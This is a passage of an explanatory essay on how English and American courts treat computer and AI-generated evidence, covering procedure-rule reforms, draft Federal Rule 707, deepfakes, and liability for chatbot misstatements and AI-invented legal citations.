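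In February and March 2026, members of the House of Lords pressed for change through amendments to the Victims and Courts Bill, which has since become an Act. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules of procedure for the criminal courts, discussed the matter on 1 May. Its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) records the committee's concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof, in every case involving computer output, that the computer had worked correctly. The committee approved draft amendments and sent them for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate.

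The burden on courts is a reasonable argument against requiring proof of reliability for computer evidence in every case, but a much weaker argument against requiring it when the defendant disputes the output and the prosecution depends on it. A simple shoplifting trial might involve a till record, CCTV footage and a message on a phone. If prosecutors had to call a witness about each device, courts with long backlogs would hear fewer cases, and most of those witnesses would only confirm what nobody disputed.

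The draft rules were more modest. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes them as encouraging compliance with conditions that are already law, which the minutes identify as sections 117 and 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Section 117 covers business documents that contain information from people. Under section 129, if the accuracy of a machine's output depends on information a person supplied, a court can't admit the output as evidence of a fact unless someone proves that the information was accurate.

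If a clerk typed a £540 payment as £450, section 129 would require proof that £450 was the right figure, which the prosecution could not provide. But if the clerk correctly entered £8,000 once and the software recorded it four times, the information the clerk supplied would be accurate. Section 129 expressly leaves in place the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set or calibrated. Stricter compliance with section 129 would therefore catch wrong input, but not the kind of fault that occurred at Dalmellington.

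The committee did not discuss the subject again on 12 June, according to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026). On 29 June it made *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October. They did not change the presumption itself or Part 20 of the Criminal Procedure Rules, which deals with hearsay and was where the committee had planned to put its amendments.

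### American rules on machine evidence

In American federal courts, hearsay is a statement that someone made outside court and that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts usually exclude it because the other side can't question the person who made it. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, only a person can make a statement, so output that a machine generates by itself is not hearsay.

In 2015, a federal appeals court applied the hearsay rule to a Google Earth image in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado*. The defendant said that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. Prosecutors produced a satellite image with a marker, labelled with coordinates, on the American side. The court ruled that the marker was not hearsay because the program had placed it automatically at coordinates an agent typed in. It said that a marker placed and labelled by hand would have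 been hearsay. The defendant could still challenge the program's accuracy under the rules on authentication.

Authentication means showing that an item is what the party offering it claims it is. Rule 901(b)(9) allows a party to authenticate a machine's output with evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it "produces an accurate result". The standard of proof is low, because the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the item authentic, not whether it is. A technician's testimony that the system has always worked well may be enough. Unlike the English presumption, though, the rule requires the party offering the output to produce some evidence.

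In *Machine Testimony* (2017), the American law professor Andrea Roth argued that courts were handling such evidence incoherently. They treated some output as hearsay, some as a physical object, and some as part of the method behind a human expert's opinion. None of these gave juries what they needed to judge the machine's own credibility. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Courts restrict hearsay because a speaker may be insincere, ambiguous, forgetful or mistaken, and jurors can't assess these dangers without seeing the speaker questioned.
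2. When a party offers a machine's output as true, jurors often rely on the machine in a similar way, since they can't work out the answer themselves.
3. Machines have "black box dangers" of their own. People may have designed one to give false results, its output may be unclear, or its analysis may be unsound.
4. Courts should therefore provide ways to test a machine's credibility, as they do for a witness.

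Jurors cannot check some computer output for themselves. A photograph of a broken window lets them see the damage, although they still rely on the camera to some extent. A program that reports the odds that a suspect's DNA is in a mixed sample gives them only its conclusion. In a New York murder case in 2016, two such programs analysed the same DNA evidence, and only one implicated the defendant. Jurors could not have told from the numbers which program to believe.

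Roth's suggestions for testing computer evidence include access to the program before trial, evidence of its inconsistent results, testimony from its designers, and instructions to jurors about its weaknesses. Some evidence might also need corroboration. These measures avoid much of the philosophical dispute about whether a machine can testify, because an output can be unsound whether or not the machine believes it or could be sincere. An instrument also needs testing when its reading decides a case. The analogy with witnesses is most useful as a reason to give defendants the means to do that testing, but it is weaker if it suggests that courtroom questioning is the best way to find a software bug.

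In 2025, a committee of judges and lawyers drafted Rule 707, which would have applied the standards for expert testimony to similar machine output presented without an expert. Under Rule 702, an expert witness may testify only if the party calling the expert shows that the testimony more likely than not will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods, and applies them reliably. Nothing clearly applied these tests when no expert presented the machine's output, as when a police officer reports a match from a facial recognition program without knowing how it works.

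According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee approved the draft by eight votes to one in May 2025, with the Justice Department opposed. The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, said the next month, "We don't know whether this should be ultimately approved," according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*. The draft received two public hearings and more than 70 written comments.

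Some critics thought the rule premature because they saw no problem yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commentators considered the term "machine-generated" too broad. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Roth preferred "computer-generated conclusions", which distinguishes a DNA program's output from a photograph.

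In *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for free markets, raised a more serious objection, that the draft rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Lawyers might read a rule for AI evidence without an expert as permission to leave the expert out, and then nobody would be in court to answer questions. Roth replied in a letter that "the status quo already allows this". If so, the rule would not create the practice, but a formal procedure could still make it more common.

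The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) rewrote the draft at its meeting on 7 May to address much of this. The new version covers only "artificial intelligence". It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The other side would get reasonable notice so that it could respond.

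The draft's explanatory note also says that when nobody can explain a system's results, judges should usually find that the method hasn't been shown to be reliable. An expert could overcome this by describing how developers trained the system and showing that it rarely makes errors, for instance through validation studies. This is close to computational reliabilism, the theory that a good enough record can justify believing the results of an opaque process. According to the note, it also matters whether the tests resembled the case at hand and whether people independent of the developer evaluated the system. These are the right questions about a truth rate that varies from one class of cases to another.

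The narrower wording might not cover an American equivalent of Horizon, which English reformers regard as the clearest case for change. The draft defines AI as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions", and an accounting system that adds up transactions probably does none of these. The definition is based on the kind of technology, although the danger comes from output that a defendant can't check.

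| Rule | How it treats output | What has to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Section 69, until 2000 | As suspect unless someone vouches for the computer | The party using the output shows that the computer worked properly or that any fault was harmless |
| English presumption, since 2000 | As an instrument's reading | Nothing, unless the other side shows that the software may have been faulty |
| Rule 901(b)(9) | As the result of a process | The party using the output gives enough evidence for a reasonable jury to accept it as authentic |
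| Rule 707, revised draft | As an expert's opinion | The party using the output persuades the judge, usually with an expert, that the AI system is reliable |

The changes would require another round of public comment, which the committee did not request. In a report dated 17 May for its parent committee's June meeting, it said it wanted technology experts and others to examine the draft in the autumn and help decide whether any rule was needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as edging towards shelving the project.

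*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the autumn meeting, held in Boston on 15 October, opened with a panel on deepfakes. Deepfakes raise a separate question because a court must decide whether a recording is genuine before considering what it proves. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the panel that she did not expect there to be a scientific method for detecting AI images in future. If she is right, courts will have to rely more on records of where a file came from. In a survey earlier in the year, only 15 of the 931 federal judges who responded said that a party in one of their cases had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, though this figure excludes fakes that nobody questioned.

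### Responsibility for what a tool says

Rules of evidence determine whether a court may rely on computer output. Courts must also decide who pays when a false output causes a loss. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered an airline's argument that its chatbot was to blame.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its answer, customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days after the airline issued their ticket. The answer linked to another page of the site, where the policy excluded travel that had already taken place. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, but Air Canada refused the reduction.

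The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless in making it, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

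Air Canada also argued that the customer could have reached the correct policy with one click. The tribunal answered that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. It awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The sum was small and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault, because a company can check the answers on its website against its own policy far more easily than a grieving customer can.

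The tribunal treated the chatbot's answer as Air Canada's statement, which is a practical way to decide whose statement a machine's output is. It did not need to know how the chatbot worked, which the airline did not explain, and it did not ask whether the chatbot had believed its answer or could be sincere. The airline's duty came from its commercial relationship with a customer, so it is much narrower than the general legal duty to tell the truth that Wachter and colleagues want for AI providers.

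Courts have also been unwilling to let lawyers blame their tools. In June 2023, an American judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting cases that ChatGPT had invented and then standing by them when questioned. The judge said there was nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable AI tool, but lawyers are responsible for the accuracy of what they file. The law firm Baker Botts mentions later sanctions for such "ghost citations".

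The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found that someone had relied on invented material from AI. Its cumulative total rose from about 120 entries in May 2025 to more than 500 by that November. The database doesn't give an error rate, because it counts only what a judge noticed and mentioned in a decision, and nobody knows how many filings used AI without any such error. Some of the growth may come from judges checking more carefully. Many of the entries involve people without lawyers, who may not know where to look up a case.

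In June 2025, the High Court in London considered a claim against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The claimant had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court warned that lawyers who put false citations before it could face proceedings for contempt, and in the worst cases a police investigation.

Strict responsibility is fair here because a lawyer can look up a citation in a few minutes. The subpostmasters were also held responsible for what a computer reported, but they had no similar way to check it. Judges have started to face the same duty to check. In October 2025, two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, acknowledged that their staff had used AI to help draft decisions the judges later withdrew because of serious errors. An intern for Neals had used ChatGPT, and a law clerk for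 Wingate had used Perplexity. Wingate said a second clerk would now review every draft, and staff would attach a printout of each case it cited.
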